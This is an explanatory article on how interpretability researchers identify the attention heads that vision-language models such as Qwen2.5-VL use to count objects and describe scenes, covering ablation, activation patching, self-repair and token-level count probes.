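# Which attention heads vision-language models use to count objects and describe scenes

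## Vision-language models, attention heads and the two tasks

A vision-language model is a language model that takes images as well as text. A user can give it a photograph and ask it to count the birds or describe the scene. The model writes its reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. A typical model has three parts. A vision encoder turns the image into vectors (lists of numbers), a small connector converts those vectors into a format the language model can use, and the language model, called the language backbone, processes them together with the text.

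The backbone consists of layers, each containing a few dozen attention heads that work in parallel. Only the heads carry information from one token to another, so any information from the image must pass through them to reach the answer. Researchers try to find out which heads a model uses for a task by changing what chosen heads contribute and comparing the answers before and after. They have tried this for counting objects and describing scenes.

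### From the image to the answer

A simple example of the counting task is a white square of 336 by 336 pixels with three black dots on it, and the question "How many dots are there?" For *Counting Circuits*, Che, Xue and colleagues (2026) made thousands of such images, with one to ten dots each, and studied counting mainly in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model from Alibaba with about seven billion parameters.

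The encoder first cuts the image into 576 patches of 14 by 14 pixels. Each patch becomes a vector and passes through 32 layers, according to Qwen Team's *Qwen2.5-VL Technical Report* (2025). In 28 of these layers, a patch exchanges information only with others in its own window of at most eight by eight patches. In the other four, it can draw on every patch in the image. The connector then joins the vectors of each group of four neighbouring patches and runs them through a two-layer network, which produces a single vector of 3,584 numbers, called an image token. The dot image becomes 144 image tokens. Che and colleagues placed each dot in the middle of a 28-pixel cell that lines up with the area covered by one image token, so no two dots share a token.

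*Interpreting DeepStack-Style Vision-Language Models* (Du, Nian and colleagues, 2026) points out that a token can carry information from outside its own area of the image, because the encoder has already mixed information between patches. The backbone may therefore have to do more than add up the tokens with a dot in them. An experiment that swaps "the tokens of one object" may also move more than that object, or leave traces of it behind.

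The image tokens enter the backbone in the same way as text. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) describes how Qwen2.5-VL puts them into the sequence like the embedding (the starting vector) of any other token. The prompt also contains a general instruction, the user's question and a marker that opens the model's turn. Attention in the backbone is causal, which means each position can draw only on itself and earlier positions. When the image comes before the question, as it usually does, the image positions hold the same vectors whether the user asks for a count or a description, and the computation for the two tasks differs only at later positions. Only the last position of the prompt has access to the whole input, which *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) gives as the reason to look there for any computation that needs all of it. The model produces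 its first answer token from that position.

To do so, it multiplies the final vector at the last position by a matrix with one column for each token in its vocabulary, about 152,000 in this case. Each product is a logit, the score of one possible next token. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials, so the probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. If the logit for "3" is 2 higher than the logit for "4", "3" is about 7.4 times as probable. Under greedy decoding, where the model always outputs the token with the highest logit, an intervention could reduce that difference from 2 to 0.5 and the answer would still be "3".

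Qwen3-VL, the next generation, also takes features from three intermediate levels of the encoder and adds them to the image positions at the first three backbone layers (Qwen Team, *Qwen3-VL Technical Report*, 2025). Overwriting the image tokens at the input therefore does not remove the image. Du and colleagues tested which entry point determines the model's answer by recolouring one object in a photograph at one entry point only. In the 8B and 32B models, recolouring the object at the input changed 65 to 74 per cent of the answers about its colour, and recolouring it at the later entry points changed none. The input is therefore the main route for colour, but a similar test would be needed to show the same for counting.

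### What an attention head computes

Each position in the sequence has a vector called the residual stream, which starts as the token's embedding. In every layer, the attention heads and an MLP, a small feed-forward network that processes each position separately, each add to this vector. At any depth, the residual stream is the sum of the embedding and everything the heads and MLPs have added so far.

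A head's work at position *i* begins with attention weights. The head multiplies the residual stream at *i* by one matrix to get a query, and the stream at each position *j* up to *i* by another to get a key. The dot product of query and key, divided by the square root of the head's width, gives a score for each *j*, and a softmax turns these scores into weights that add up to 1. The rest follows in the three steps that Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, set out. The head multiplies each earlier vector by a value matrix, averages the results according to the attention weights, and multiplies the average by an output matrix. For a layer with *H* heads this gives

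$$r_i^h = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}^h \, W_V^h x_j \qquad\qquad \mathrm{Attn}(x)_i = \sum_{h=1}^{H} W_O^h \, r_i^h$$

where $x_j$ is the layer's input at position *j*, $A_{ij}^h$ the weight that head *h* gives position *j*, and $W_O^h r_i^h$ the head's output. The weights settle where the head takes information from; the value and output matrices settle what it takes and in which form it passes it on. A map of attention weights shows only the first of these.

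Programmers usually write the second formula differently, stacking the results of all heads into one long vector and multiplying it by a single large matrix $W_O$. Elhage and colleagues note that this is the same computation as multiplying each head's result by its own slice of $W_O$ and adding up the products. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, each of the 28 heads produces 128 numbers, so the stacked vector has 3,584 numbers and each head's slice is 3,584 by 128.

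The sum makes experiments on single heads possible. An experimenter can delete one term or replace it with a different vector without changing the other 27 terms in that layer, because each head computes its term from the layer's input, not from another head's output. The experimenter has to edit the head's output rather than its keys or values, because Qwen2.5-VL uses grouped-query attention, in which several heads share keys and values (*Attention-guided Fine-tuning of Multimodal Large Language Models Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) gives the arrangement for the 3B model). In the 7B model, 28 heads share four sets of keys and values, so a change to one set affects seven heads.

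The MLP of that layer and all the layers above it read the altered residual stream and may respond to it, so the head's measured effect includes those responses. *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (2023) writes the logit of a token as a sum with one term for each attention block, one for each MLP and one for the embedding. Each attention term can be split further into one term per head. These sums leave out layer normalisation, a rescaling step that, for a fixed input, mostly reweights the terms, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Understanding AI from the Inside*. A head may add to the logit of "3" directly, or it may add nothing directly and still be necessary because a head ten layers later depends on the information it moved.

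The two models that matter most for counting and description differ somewhat in size. Che and colleagues give the figures for the counting model, and *Gaze Heads* (Gandikota and Bau, 2026), a study of how models describe comic strips, gives them for the description model.

| | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Backbone layers | 28 | 36 |
| Heads per layer | 28 | 32 |
| Heads in the backbone | 784 | 1,152 |
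| Width of one head | 128 | 128 |
| Width of the residual stream | 3,584 | 4,096 |
| Where the image enters | Input | Input and first three layers |

A set of 100 heads is therefore 12.8 per cent of one backbone and 8.7 per cent of the other. Such shares make little sense for some newer models. According to *ReLoop-UME* (2026), Qwen3.5-2B has only six layers with full attention and 18 with linear attention, a variant that needs less computation and does not calculate a separate softmax weight for every earlier token.

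These totals exclude the attention heads in the vision encoder. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's encoder has 512, with 16 in each of 32 layers. Most studies of counting and description don't test these heads, so "the heads a model uses to count" nearly always means heads in the backbone, which receives image tokens that the encoder has already processed. If the encoder has done part of the counting, an experiment on the backbone cannot show which encoder heads did it.

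### Measuring a count and measuring a description

Counting suits this kind of experiment well. Che and colleagues asked their models to reply with the number only, so that the first token is the answer and the experimenter can read it from one position in one pass. (A tokeniser that splits numbers into digits writes ten as two tokens, and there the first token alone no longer settles the answer.) There is one right answer, and a wrong one is wrong by a definite amount. With $y$ for the true count, $p$ for the model's and $N$ for the number of images, the usual measures are

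- exact accuracy, the share of images with $p = y$;
- mean absolute error, $\frac{1}{N}\sum |p - y|$, the average distance from the true count;
- off-by-one accuracy, the share of images with $|p - y| \le 1$.

Che and colleagues also report a root mean square error, which gives more weight to large errors. Their results on the dot images show how far the measures can diverge. The first row of the table is a baseline, calculated for a model that always answers "5" on a set of images where each count from one to ten dots is equally common. LLaVA-1.5-7B is an older open model.

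| Dot images | Exact accuracy | Mean absolute error | Off-by-one accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "5" | 10% | 2.5 | 30% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 24.07% | 4.46 | 39.22% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 73.22% | 0.32 | 95.21% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 76.12% | 0.25 | 96.21% |

LLaVA-1.5 does better than the constant answer on exact accuracy but much worse on mean absolute error. The scoring rule may explain part of this. When a reply contains no readable number, Che and colleagues enter −1 as the model's count, which adds 11 to the total error for an image of ten dots and 2 for an image of one. An intervention that garbles the model's output would then look like a severe loss of counting ability, especially on images with more dots. In the last row, 76.12 per cent of answers are exact and 96.21 per cent are within one, so the remaining 3.79 per cent miss by at least two and the mean absolute error cannot be below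 0.28. The printed 0.25 suggests a slip, or an average over a different set of answers. The difference is too small to change the ranking, but it is as large as some of the effects one might hope to find by removing a single head.

Because the answer is one token, an experimenter can also skip these measures and record the logits, for instance how far the logit for "3" exceeds the logit for "5". Logits are more sensitive and can change even when the answers do not. Du and colleagues saw this when they weakened the colours only at the image input. The unchanged later entries gained influence over the relative scores of two colour words, even where the weakening alone caused no errors. Whether such a shift counts as a loss depends on what the study set out to explain, and a study that reports only logits does not show how many answers would change.

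Descriptions are harder to measure. A description may run to a hundred tokens, and the model makes a new pass for each one, taking its own earlier words as part of the input. One changed word near the start can alter everything after it, so text generated under an intervention soon can't be compared word for word with the original. Barez and colleagues note that most methods for tracing a computation through a model's components explain a single token, and that behaviour spanning many generated tokens remains difficult to isolate.

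Descriptions also have no single right answer to compare them with. One option is to measure object recall, the share of the objects in the image that the description mentions. A hallucination count is the number of objects the description mentions that are not in the image. Both measures need a reliable list of what the image contains and a rule for matching words (does "couch" match "sofa"?). Both also depend on length. If an intervention makes the model write half as much, recall and the number of hallucinated objects will probably both fall, and a reader who sees only the hallucination count might conclude that the intervention made the model more truthful. The length of the descriptions should therefore be reported with both measures.

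The other option is a judge model, a second language model that scores the description. Gandikota and Bau used one in a restricted form. Their images are strips of six comic panels, and the judge, a Claude model, is given the strip and the text and picks the panel that the text fits best. Text that is garbled or can't be matched to a panel counts as a miss, and a random guess would be right one time in six. This gives the description task something close to the single right answer that counting has. However, the score measures only which part of the image the model described, so a text can pass even if half its details are wrong.

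### What it means to rely on a head

Saying that a model relies on a head can mean different things. In the weakest sense, the head's attention weights follow the dots or the panel being described. This shows where the head gets its information, but not whether any later layer uses it. In a stronger sense, the head's output raises the logit of the right number, but other heads may raise it just as much, so the model may not need this one. Che and colleagues regard a complete account of the parts involved in counting as out of reach, partly because large models contain such backup heads.

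In most of the experiments, a head is used for a task in the causal sense that changing its output makes the model do worse. A finding of this kind is incomplete without details of what replaced the output (zeros, an average or a value from another image), how crowded the test images were, and which measure fell. It also needs a comparison, because removing a head that the model needs to form any sentence will lower counting accuracy without that making it a counting head. A usable claim is therefore roughly that, on these images and by this measure, a given change to this head harms the task more than the same change to control heads, which are other heads chosen for comparison, usually at random and ideally from the same layers.

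## What removing or replacing a head's output can show

An attention map that follows the dots in an image, or a correlation between a head's output and the number of dots, shows only that the head's activity correlates with counting. Experiments that change the output can support two further claims: that the head is necessary, meaning the model counts worse without its normal output, and that the head is sufficient, meaning that changing its output is enough to change the answer. Neither claim implies the other, because a head can be necessary even if its output is the same for every image, and it can be sufficient even if the model would count just as well without it.

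Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, review how researchers came to accept that attention maps are not enough to explain a model's predictions. Studies of text models around 2019 found that very different attention patterns could lead to the same prediction, and that removing the tokens with the most attention often had little effect. Michel and colleagues then tested the effect of removing the 144 heads of BERT, an early text model. Most heads contributed little, and those with the highest average attention weights were not necessarily the ones that mattered.

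To test whether the model needs a head, an experimenter takes an input the model handles correctly, replaces the head's output with something that lacks the relevant information, and checks whether the answer gets worse. To test whether the head is sufficient, the experimenter takes an input that leads to a different answer, inserts the head's output from the original input, and checks whether the original answer returns.

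### Deleting what a head writes

Let $a(x)$ be the head's output on an input $x$ (an image with its question), $M(x)$ the model's prediction, and $M(x;\, a \leftarrow v)$ its prediction when the experimenter overwrites the head's output with $v$ and lets the later layers run as usual. Three common ablations differ only in $v$:

$$v_{\text{zero}} = 0 \qquad\quad v_{\text{mean}} = \mathbb{E}_{X' \sim D}\,[a(X')] \qquad\quad v_{\text{resample}} = a(X'), \;\; X' \sim D$$

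Here $D$ is a set of reference inputs and $X'$ is an input drawn at random from $D$. Zero ablation sets the head's output to zero, mean ablation replaces it with the head's average output, and resampling replaces it with the head's output on an unrelated input.

Zero ablation is the simplest of these, but zero is an arbitrary value. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) got noisy results from it when they studied GPT-2 small, a text model from 2019 with 144 heads. They suggest that later components may rely on a head's average output as a kind of constant. Each sentence in their task, which many later ablation studies also use, introduces two people, such as Mary and John, and breaks off after words like "John gave a drink to", where the model should supply "Mary".

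A small example shows how this could mislead a study of counting. Suppose that, along one direction in the residual stream, one head writes 2.0 plus a count signal that rises evenly from −0.5 for one dot to 0.5 for ten. Another head writes 2.0 for every image. If each count from one to ten is equally common, both heads' outputs average 2.0. The table gives the change each replacement makes on an image with ten dots.

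| Replacement | Head with a count signal (normally 2.5) | Constant head (normally 2.0) |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | −2.5 | −2.0 |
| Mean | −0.5 | 0 |
| Value from a one-dot image | −1.0 | 0 |

Zero ablation changes the two heads' outputs by similar amounts, although only one of them carries the count. Removing the constant can still make the answer wrong. Suppose a neuron in a later MLP passes on only the part of its input above 1.0, and its input is the 2.0 from the constant head plus a count signal of −0.5 to 0.5 from elsewhere. Normally the neuron's output runs from 0.5 for one dot to 1.5 for ten. After zero ablation of the constant head, the neuron's input is at most 0.5, so it outputs 0 for every image and the count is lost. The model needs the constant head in this case, even though the head holds no information about the number of dots. Mean ablation would leave the head's output unchanged,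 so it would not identify the head as important.

Mean ablation keeps whatever the reference inputs have in common, so what it removes depends on which inputs are averaged. If every reference image has three dots, the average still contains that count. In all of Wang and colleagues' test sentences, one name occurs twice, and the model uses the repetition to find the answer. Averaging over those sentences would have preserved that clue, so they used sentences with three different names instead. They averaged separately for each sentence template to keep the grammar constant. A counting study would similarly need reference inputs with the same question and prompt layout but images that vary in count.

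The mean can also be a value the head never produces. A head that writes 1 for odd counts and −1 for even counts averages zero on the dot images. Resampling avoids this by taking a value from a real input, but it inserts wrong information. In the example above, resampling causes twice the average squared change that mean ablation does, because the inserted signal varies as much as the original.

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways in which a replacement does harm. Deletion is the loss of what the head's output conveyed about the input. Spoofing is the harm from the inserted value itself, which may make the input resemble a different one or conflict with what the other components carry. Zero ablation, mean ablation and resampling all delete the same information, because none of their replacements depends on the current input. If one of them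 does more damage than another, the difference must therefore come from spoofing. To keep spoofing as low as possible, Li and Janson look for the constant that does the least damage:

$$a^{*} = \arg\min_{v} \; \mathbb{E}_{X \sim D}\; \mathcal{L}\big(M(X;\, a \leftarrow v),\; M(X)\big)$$

The loss $\mathcal{L}$ compares the altered model's prediction with the intact model's, not with the correct answer. Li and Janson start from the mean and improve the constant by gradient descent. They tested this "optimal ablation" on attention heads and MLPs in GPT-2 small, using the name task. At the median component, it did 11.1 per cent of the damage done by zero ablation, 17.7 per cent of that done by resampling and 33.0 per cent of that done by mean ablation. By this measure, almost nine tenths of the damage from zero ablation at that component did not come from lost information. The proportions could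 be quite different in a large vision-language model, but the best constant would still do no more damage on average than the other three methods, since by definition no replacement that ignores the input does less.

### Copying a value from another image

Activation patching takes the replacement from an input that the experimenter has chosen for a particular difference. For counting, this could be an image with three dots and a copy of it with two more dots added. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe the standard procedure in three runs:

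1. The clean run uses the three-dot image, and the experimenter saves the output of every head.
2. The corrupted run uses the five-dot image, and the experimenter records the answer.
3. The patched run uses the five-dot image again, but with one head's output overwritten by its saved value from the clean run.

With LD for the logit of "3" minus the logit of "5", the effect of the patch is

$$\frac{\text{LD}_{\text{patched}} - \text{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}{\text{LD}_{\text{clean}} - \text{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

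A value of 0 means the patch changed nothing, and 1 means it fully restored the clean logit difference. If LD is 4 in the clean run, −4 in the corrupted run and −1 in the patched run, the effect is 3/8, or 0.375. That would be a large effect for one head out of 784, but the model still answers "5", so patching this head alone is not enough to change the answer.

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, call this direction denoising. In noising, the experimenter copies the five-dot value into the run on the three-dot image. Denoising tests whether a head's output is enough to restore an answer, and noising tests whether the model needs that output to keep the answer. If a paper mentions only "patching" a head, readers can't tell which of these it tested.

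Patching is more selective than ablation. A head may carry information about the language of the question, the expected form of the answer and the number of dots, and ablating it removes all of this at once. Patching between two images with the same question changes only what differs between the images, so the choice of images determines what the experiment can find. For example, adding two dots also increases the amount of black in the image, so a head that responds to total dark area would be mistaken for one that carries the count unless the experimenter makes the dots smaller to compensate. Images are easier to align than text prompts because two images of the same size always produce the same number of image tokens, while two prompts line up only if the words that differ have the same number of tokens.

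A successful denoising patch shows that the head's output is sufficient in a particular context. *PatchLens* (2026), a guide to these techniques for non-experts, limits the conclusion to the input that receives the patch. The rest of that run is still in place, including the question and all the components that turn a count into a word.

The patch also doesn't show where the model worked out the count. If a head in layer 10 gathers the count and a head in layer 20 passes it on, copying the output of the layer-20 head restores the answer even though the layer-10 head still carries the wrong number. *Weight Patching* (2026) therefore distinguishes the places where information takes effect during a run, which activation patching can locate, from the weights that produce it. Wang and colleagues developed path patching to trace routes between heads by changing only what selected later components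 receive from a head. An experimenter could use it to test whether the layer-20 head gets the count from the layer-10 head.

### Changing the attention weights

The interventions so far replace a head's output. An experimenter can also change the attention weights and let the head compute its output from them. To block attention from position $i$ to a set of positions $B$, the experimenter sets the corresponding scores to minus infinity before the softmax, which gives

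$$A'_{ij} = 0 \;\text{ for } j \in B, \qquad\quad A'_{ij} = \frac{A_{ij}}{1 - \sum_{k \in B} A_{ik}} \;\text{ for all other } j$$

If $B$ contains the image tokens and $i$ is the last position of the prompt, this tests whether the head needs to take information from the image tokens at that point. If the model then fails to count, that supports the claim that it does. But the remaining weights have to add up to 1 again, so if the head had 0.9 of its attention on the image, every other weight becomes ten times as large. Setting the image weights to zero after the softmax leaves the other weights unchanged, but it shrinks the output because the weights then add up to only 0.1. If blocking has no effect, the head may still use information from the image, since an earlier text position outside $B$ could have already picked it up.

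To redirect attention, the experimenter chooses new weights $\tilde{A}_{ij}$ that add up to 1, and the head's output becomes

$$\tilde{a}_i = W_O \sum_{j \le i} \tilde{A}_{ij}\, W_V x_j$$

Changing a head's attention while keeping its value and output matrices fixed changes only where the head takes information from. Singh and colleagues (2024), cited by Li and Janson, did this in text models by setting a head's attention so that it copied from the previous token. In a comic strip, a researcher could move a head's attention from the second panel to the fourth while the model describes the second. If the description switches to the fourth panel, changing where that head attends is enough to change which panel the model describes.

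### When either of two heads is enough

Suppose heads A and B both deliver the count to a later component, which needs only one of them. Removing either head alone changes nothing, because the other still delivers the count, but removing both leaves the model unable to answer correctly. Heimersheim and Nanda compare this arrangement to an OR gate and contrast it with an AND gate, where the later component needs both heads.

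| Intervention | Either head is enough (OR) | Both heads are required (AND) |
|---|---|---|
| Remove A or B alone | Answer survives | Answer lost |
| Remove both | Answer lost | Answer lost |
| Restore A or B alone in a corrupted run | Answer returns | Answer still wrong |
| Restore both | Answer returns | Answer returns |

Removing heads one at a time misses both heads in the OR case, and restoring them one at a time misses both in the AND case. A study that uses only one of these methods can therefore overlook heads that the model uses, and readers cannot detect the omission from that study's results alone.

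The result also depends on what is measured. Suppose heads A and B each add 3 to the logit difference between "3" and "5", and the rest of the model puts "5" ahead by 2. With both heads, "3" leads by 4. With one head it leads by 1, and with neither it trails by 2. Removing either head alone therefore lowers the logit difference by 3 but doesn't change accuracy. If the later component instead passes on the same signal whether it receives the count from one head or both, removing one head doesn't change the logits either, and only removing both shows that the model uses them.

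Testing every pair of heads in Qwen2.5-VL-7B would take 306,936 experiments, and larger sets are far too numerous to test. Wang and colleagues tried to work around this problem with a test they call completeness. They had identified 26 heads that, with all other heads replaced by their averages, reproduced 87 per cent of GPT-2 small's logit difference on the name task. If the model used only those heads for the task, removing some of them should have done as much harm in the full model as in the reduced one. It did when they chose the heads at random or by type. When they searched step by step for the sets that would make the two models differ most, they found gaps of up to 3.09 between the two logit differences, which is large given that the intact model's logit difference is 3.56. The full model could evidently draw on heads outside the 26.

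Kadem and Zheng conclude that when heads interact, importance is not a fixed property of each one. The effect of removing A depends on whether B is there. A ranking of heads by their individual effects leaves this out, which is a reason to remove heads in groups as well. (The size of the group is then one more choice that can affect the result.)

### States the model never meets

All these experiments overwrite a head's output, which creates a combination of internal values that may be impossible on any input and that training did not prepare the model for. The model may then fail because this combination is unfamiliar, rather than because it has lost something it uses for counting. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, consider this a fundamental problem with ablation. The documentation of *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for analysing reward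 models, includes a similar warning about patching, especially zero ablation.

Rushing and Nanda measured part of the disturbance in Pythia-160M, a small text model. They ablated a head in the last attention layer and looked at the 2 per cent of tokens where it had contributed most to the correct prediction. The overall size of the residual stream fell in 100 per cent of these cases under zero ablation, 98.75 per cent under mean ablation and 90.66 per cent under resampling. Normalisation then scaled up what remained. For another head in that layer, zero ablation sometimes raised the logit of the correct token even though the head had been supporting it.

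Adding random noise to the input also produces a corrupted run, but Zhang and Nanda found signs that it disrupts more than the information of interest. On the name task, GPT-2 small has "name mover" heads that copy a name into the answer and normally place 0.58 of their attention on the right name. When Zhang and Nanda corrupted the sentence by replacing one name with another, these heads attended to the newly correct name as usual. When they added noise to the name's embedding, the heads split their attention almost evenly, with 0.26 on one name and 0.21 on the other. Restoring the four heads that guide the name movers recovered the whole logit difference after the replacement, but only about half of it after the noise. Zhang and Nanda call this evidence tentative.

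Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues (2025) made this comparison with images in *What Do VLMs NOTICE?*. They built pairs that differ in one property, such as a puppy lying on grass and a goat lying on grass, and ran patching experiments on BLIP and LLaVA-1.5, two older vision-language models. MLPs in the middle layers had clear effects with image pairs, but only the last MLP layers stood out with noise. They conclude that noise is unreliable, partly because earlier studies of text models had also found the middle layers important. That reason assumes that vision-language models should resemble text models, which such an experiment might be expected to test. The paired photographs can also differ in the background, a problem that counting studies can avoid by erasing a single dot and leaving the rest of the image unchanged.

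Matched images reduce the disturbance but don't remove it. After a patch, one head carries "five" while the other 27 heads in its layer carry "three", a combination no real image would produce. The choice of ablation still considerably affects which components look important. In Li and Janson's comparison on GPT-2 small, the ranking of components from matched sentences had a correlation of 0.590 with the ranking from zero ablation, 0.825 with the ranking from mean ablation, and 0.907 with the ranking from optimal ablation. Rushing and Nanda recommend avoiding zero ablation or holding the normalisation fixed. Applying the same replacement to control heads gives some idea of how much damage the intervention itself does.

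General damage could make a model miscount, but it would be unlikely to make the model consistently answer "5" when the inserted value comes from an image with five dots and "7" when it comes from an image with seven. A patch that moves the answer to the number in the source image is therefore better evidence than a drop in accuracy. The logit difference alone does not establish that the answer moved this way. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that a corrupted run usually gives the wrong answer a high logit, so a patch that merely damages the model can lower that logit and look like a partial recovery. Checking the logits of the right and wrong answers separately would reveal this.

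### Heads and layers that compensate

Removing or replacing a head's output can put the model in an unusual internal state, which can make the head look more important than it is. Other parts of the model can also compensate for the change, making the head look less important than it is, and there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel out.

Wang and colleagues found compensation by accident when they removed all the name mover heads in GPT-2 small at once. They expected the model to fail, but the logit difference fell by only 5 per cent because other heads had begun to copy the name. They labelled the eight with the largest direct influence "backup name mover heads". In the OR gate described above, both heads deliver the count all along, whereas some of these backup heads contributed little until the main heads were removed.

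They guessed that the cause was dropout, a training method that switches off random parts of a network so that it learns to cope without them. But McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found the same kind of behaviour in a text model with seven billion parameters trained without dropout. They removed whole attention layers rather than single heads while the model completed 1,209 factual statements. When the removed layer was in the middle of the network, changes in later layers made up for about 70 per cent of the lost logit.

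Rushing and Nanda then measured compensation for single heads on ordinary text. They start from a head's direct effect (DE), which is the amount its output adds to the logit of the correct token without help from later components. If nothing later responded to the removal, the logit would change by exactly as much as the direct effect, so they define

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}$$

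If a head directly adds 0.5 to the logit and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Experiments on several families of text models have shown self-repair in many later layers. It was usually incomplete, but it varied greatly from token to token and sometimes left the logit higher than before the removal.

"Self-repair" suggests that the model notices a fault and fixes it, but part of the effect is simple arithmetic. Normalisation divides the residual stream by a factor $S$ that is proportional to its size. If removing a head reduces this factor to $S'$, and nothing except normalisation comes after the head, the change in the logit is

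$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

If a token has a logit of 15 and removing a head with a direct effect of 0.5 makes $S/S'$ equal to 1.02, the logit changes by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21. The decrease of about 2 per cent in $S$ offsets more than half of the loss, without any other head compensating. Rushing and Nanda attribute perhaps 30 per cent of self-repair to this mechanism, though they stress that the figure is rough.

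Another part of self-repair comes from MLPs that normally cancel some of what a head writes. If a head adds 1.0 to a logit and a later MLP subtracts 0.7 in response, their net effect is 0.3. Removing the head also removes the MLP's response, so the logit falls by 0.3 and self-repair is 0.7. The ablation correctly shows what the output loses without the head, while the direct effect overstates the head's contribution. When a backup head compensates, the small drop instead understates the removed head's contribution. Both cases can produce the same self-repair score, so an experimenter has to check which later components changed to know which measurement is misleading.

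Rushing and Nanda think the search for important heads can still work despite compensation, because a few heads usually have much larger effects than the rest and should stand out even after losing part of their measured effect. This is reasonable for the strongest heads, but it helps less with those near the cut-off, where uneven compensation can decide which heads a study includes. It also did not help with the name movers, whose joint removal caused a drop of only 5 per cent. Denoising can find such heads when each is sufficient to restore the answer. An experimenter can also prevent later components from compensating by freezing them at their normal values while removing a head. This isolates the head's direct effect but hides any contribution it makes by passing information to those components. A head that gathers the count early in the backbone may contribute only in that way.

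## Where the count is held: evidence from tokens and layers

Removing a head that computes a count can make the model miscount, but so can removing a head that only copies one. To distinguish them, an experimenter needs to know where in the model a count already exists. If the image tokens contain the total before the question begins, heads at the last position only need to copy it, but if the tokens represent separate objects without a total, those heads must add them up.

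Hasani, Izadi and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Counting Mechanisms in Large Language and Vision-Language Models*, looked for the count by patching whole tokens instead of single heads. They worked mainly with Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, a text model of the same size. The images showed one to nine coloured shapes, such as circles and stars, at random places on a plain background. Some images repeated one shape in one colour, and others mixed shapes and colours. For the patching experiments, each shape was the size of one patch so that it would not spread over several. The text versions were lists such as "apple, apple, apple". Even on these simple images, Qwen2.5-VL-7B counted identical shapes correctly in only 31 to 44 per cent of cases, depending on the form and position of the question.

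Setting all image tokens to zero lowered the probability of the correct number by 0.65 on average, while zeroing the question tokens lowered it by 0.05. When Hasani and colleagues copied the image tokens from one image into a run on another, the answer tended to follow the source image. This is expected because the image tokens are the model's only access to the image, and the same would happen if they held only separate shapes. Testing whether they hold a count requires examining individual tokens.

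### Reading a number from one token

Hasani and colleagues built a tool for this, CountScope, after the logit lens proved too noisy for numbers. (The logit lens multiplies an intermediate vector by the model's output matrix to see which words it favours.) CountScope works in four steps:

1. Run the model on the source, for example an image with five squares, and save the vectors at the token of interest, layer by layer.
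2. Prepare a very simple target input, which contains a placeholder item and a question about how many there are.
3. Run the model on the target, but overwrite the placeholder's vectors with the saved ones.
4. Record the probability of each number in the answer.

If the token held only "a square", the answer should be "1". The table gives the probability of the number that matches the item's place in the sequence. In images, the sequence runs left to right and top to bottom, the same order as the image tokens.

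| Source | 1st item | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text, one word repeated | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Text, different words | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.57 |
| Images of identical shapes | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.34 | 0.76 |
| Photographs | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.29 | 0.21 |

The first column is weak evidence, because a lone placeholder counts as one anyway. The later columns suggest a running count, which is very clear in repetitive text but much less clear in images. The fourth shape was read as "5" more often than as "4". In photographs, the readings were too low, with the fourth object most often read as "3" and the fifth as "4".

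A running count should also affect what comes after it. Hasani and colleagues took the last *k* items of a source and wrote them over the first *k* items of a target. Suppose the source has five shapes, the target has four and *k* is 2. If the later tokens simply count on from the number they find, the third shape in the target becomes number six and the fourth becomes number seven, so the model should answer

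$$\tilde r = N_{\text{source}} + N_{\text{target}} - k = 5 + 4 - 2 = 7$$

They measured how far the answer moved from the target's original answer $r'$ to the predicted one with a causal influence score, in which $P$ is a probability before the patch and $P^*$ the probability after it:

$$\text{CI} = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big[\big(P^*(\tilde r) - P(\tilde r)\big) + \big(P(r') - P^*(r')\big)\Big]$$

A score of 1 means that the answer moved completely. With the question after the image, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 0.22 for one transferred item, 0.42 for two and 0.49 for three. These effects are partial, but they are hard to explain if the encoder does all the counting, because it has finished processing both images before the patch and neither image contains seven shapes. Some of the counting therefore seems to happen in the backbone while it processes the image tokens, which means that heads at image positions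 take part.

Hasani and colleagues also swapped items at the end of the sequence. When the last shape came from an image with more shapes, the model tended to give that image's total. When it came from an image with fewer, the model tended to give the target image's total minus one, which is the highest number left among the target's own tokens. The score was 0.66 in both cases. The model seems to use the largest number in the image tokens rather than the number at the final object. A head that does this could attend to a single token, so its attention map would not look like counting.

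### Commas in text and background in images

In text, the commas hold the count more reliably than the words do. In a list of different fruits, CountScope read the right number from the eighth word with a probability of 0.05, and "9" from the eighth comma with a probability of 0.90. Most commas appear to hold the number of the next item. Replacing every comma's vectors with those of the first comma lowered the probability of the right answer by 0.75 in lists of repeated words and by 0.97 in lists of different words.

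This does not mean that the model needs commas. Without any separators, Qwen2.5-7B counted repeated words correctly in 97 to 100 per cent of cases, slightly more often than with them. When Hasani and colleagues replaced some of the commas with other separators, accuracy fell to 8 per cent. The model uses commas when they are there and misleading commas harm it, but it has another way to count when they are absent. (Llama 3, another text model, did not cope nearly as well without separators and got 19 to 25 per cent right.)

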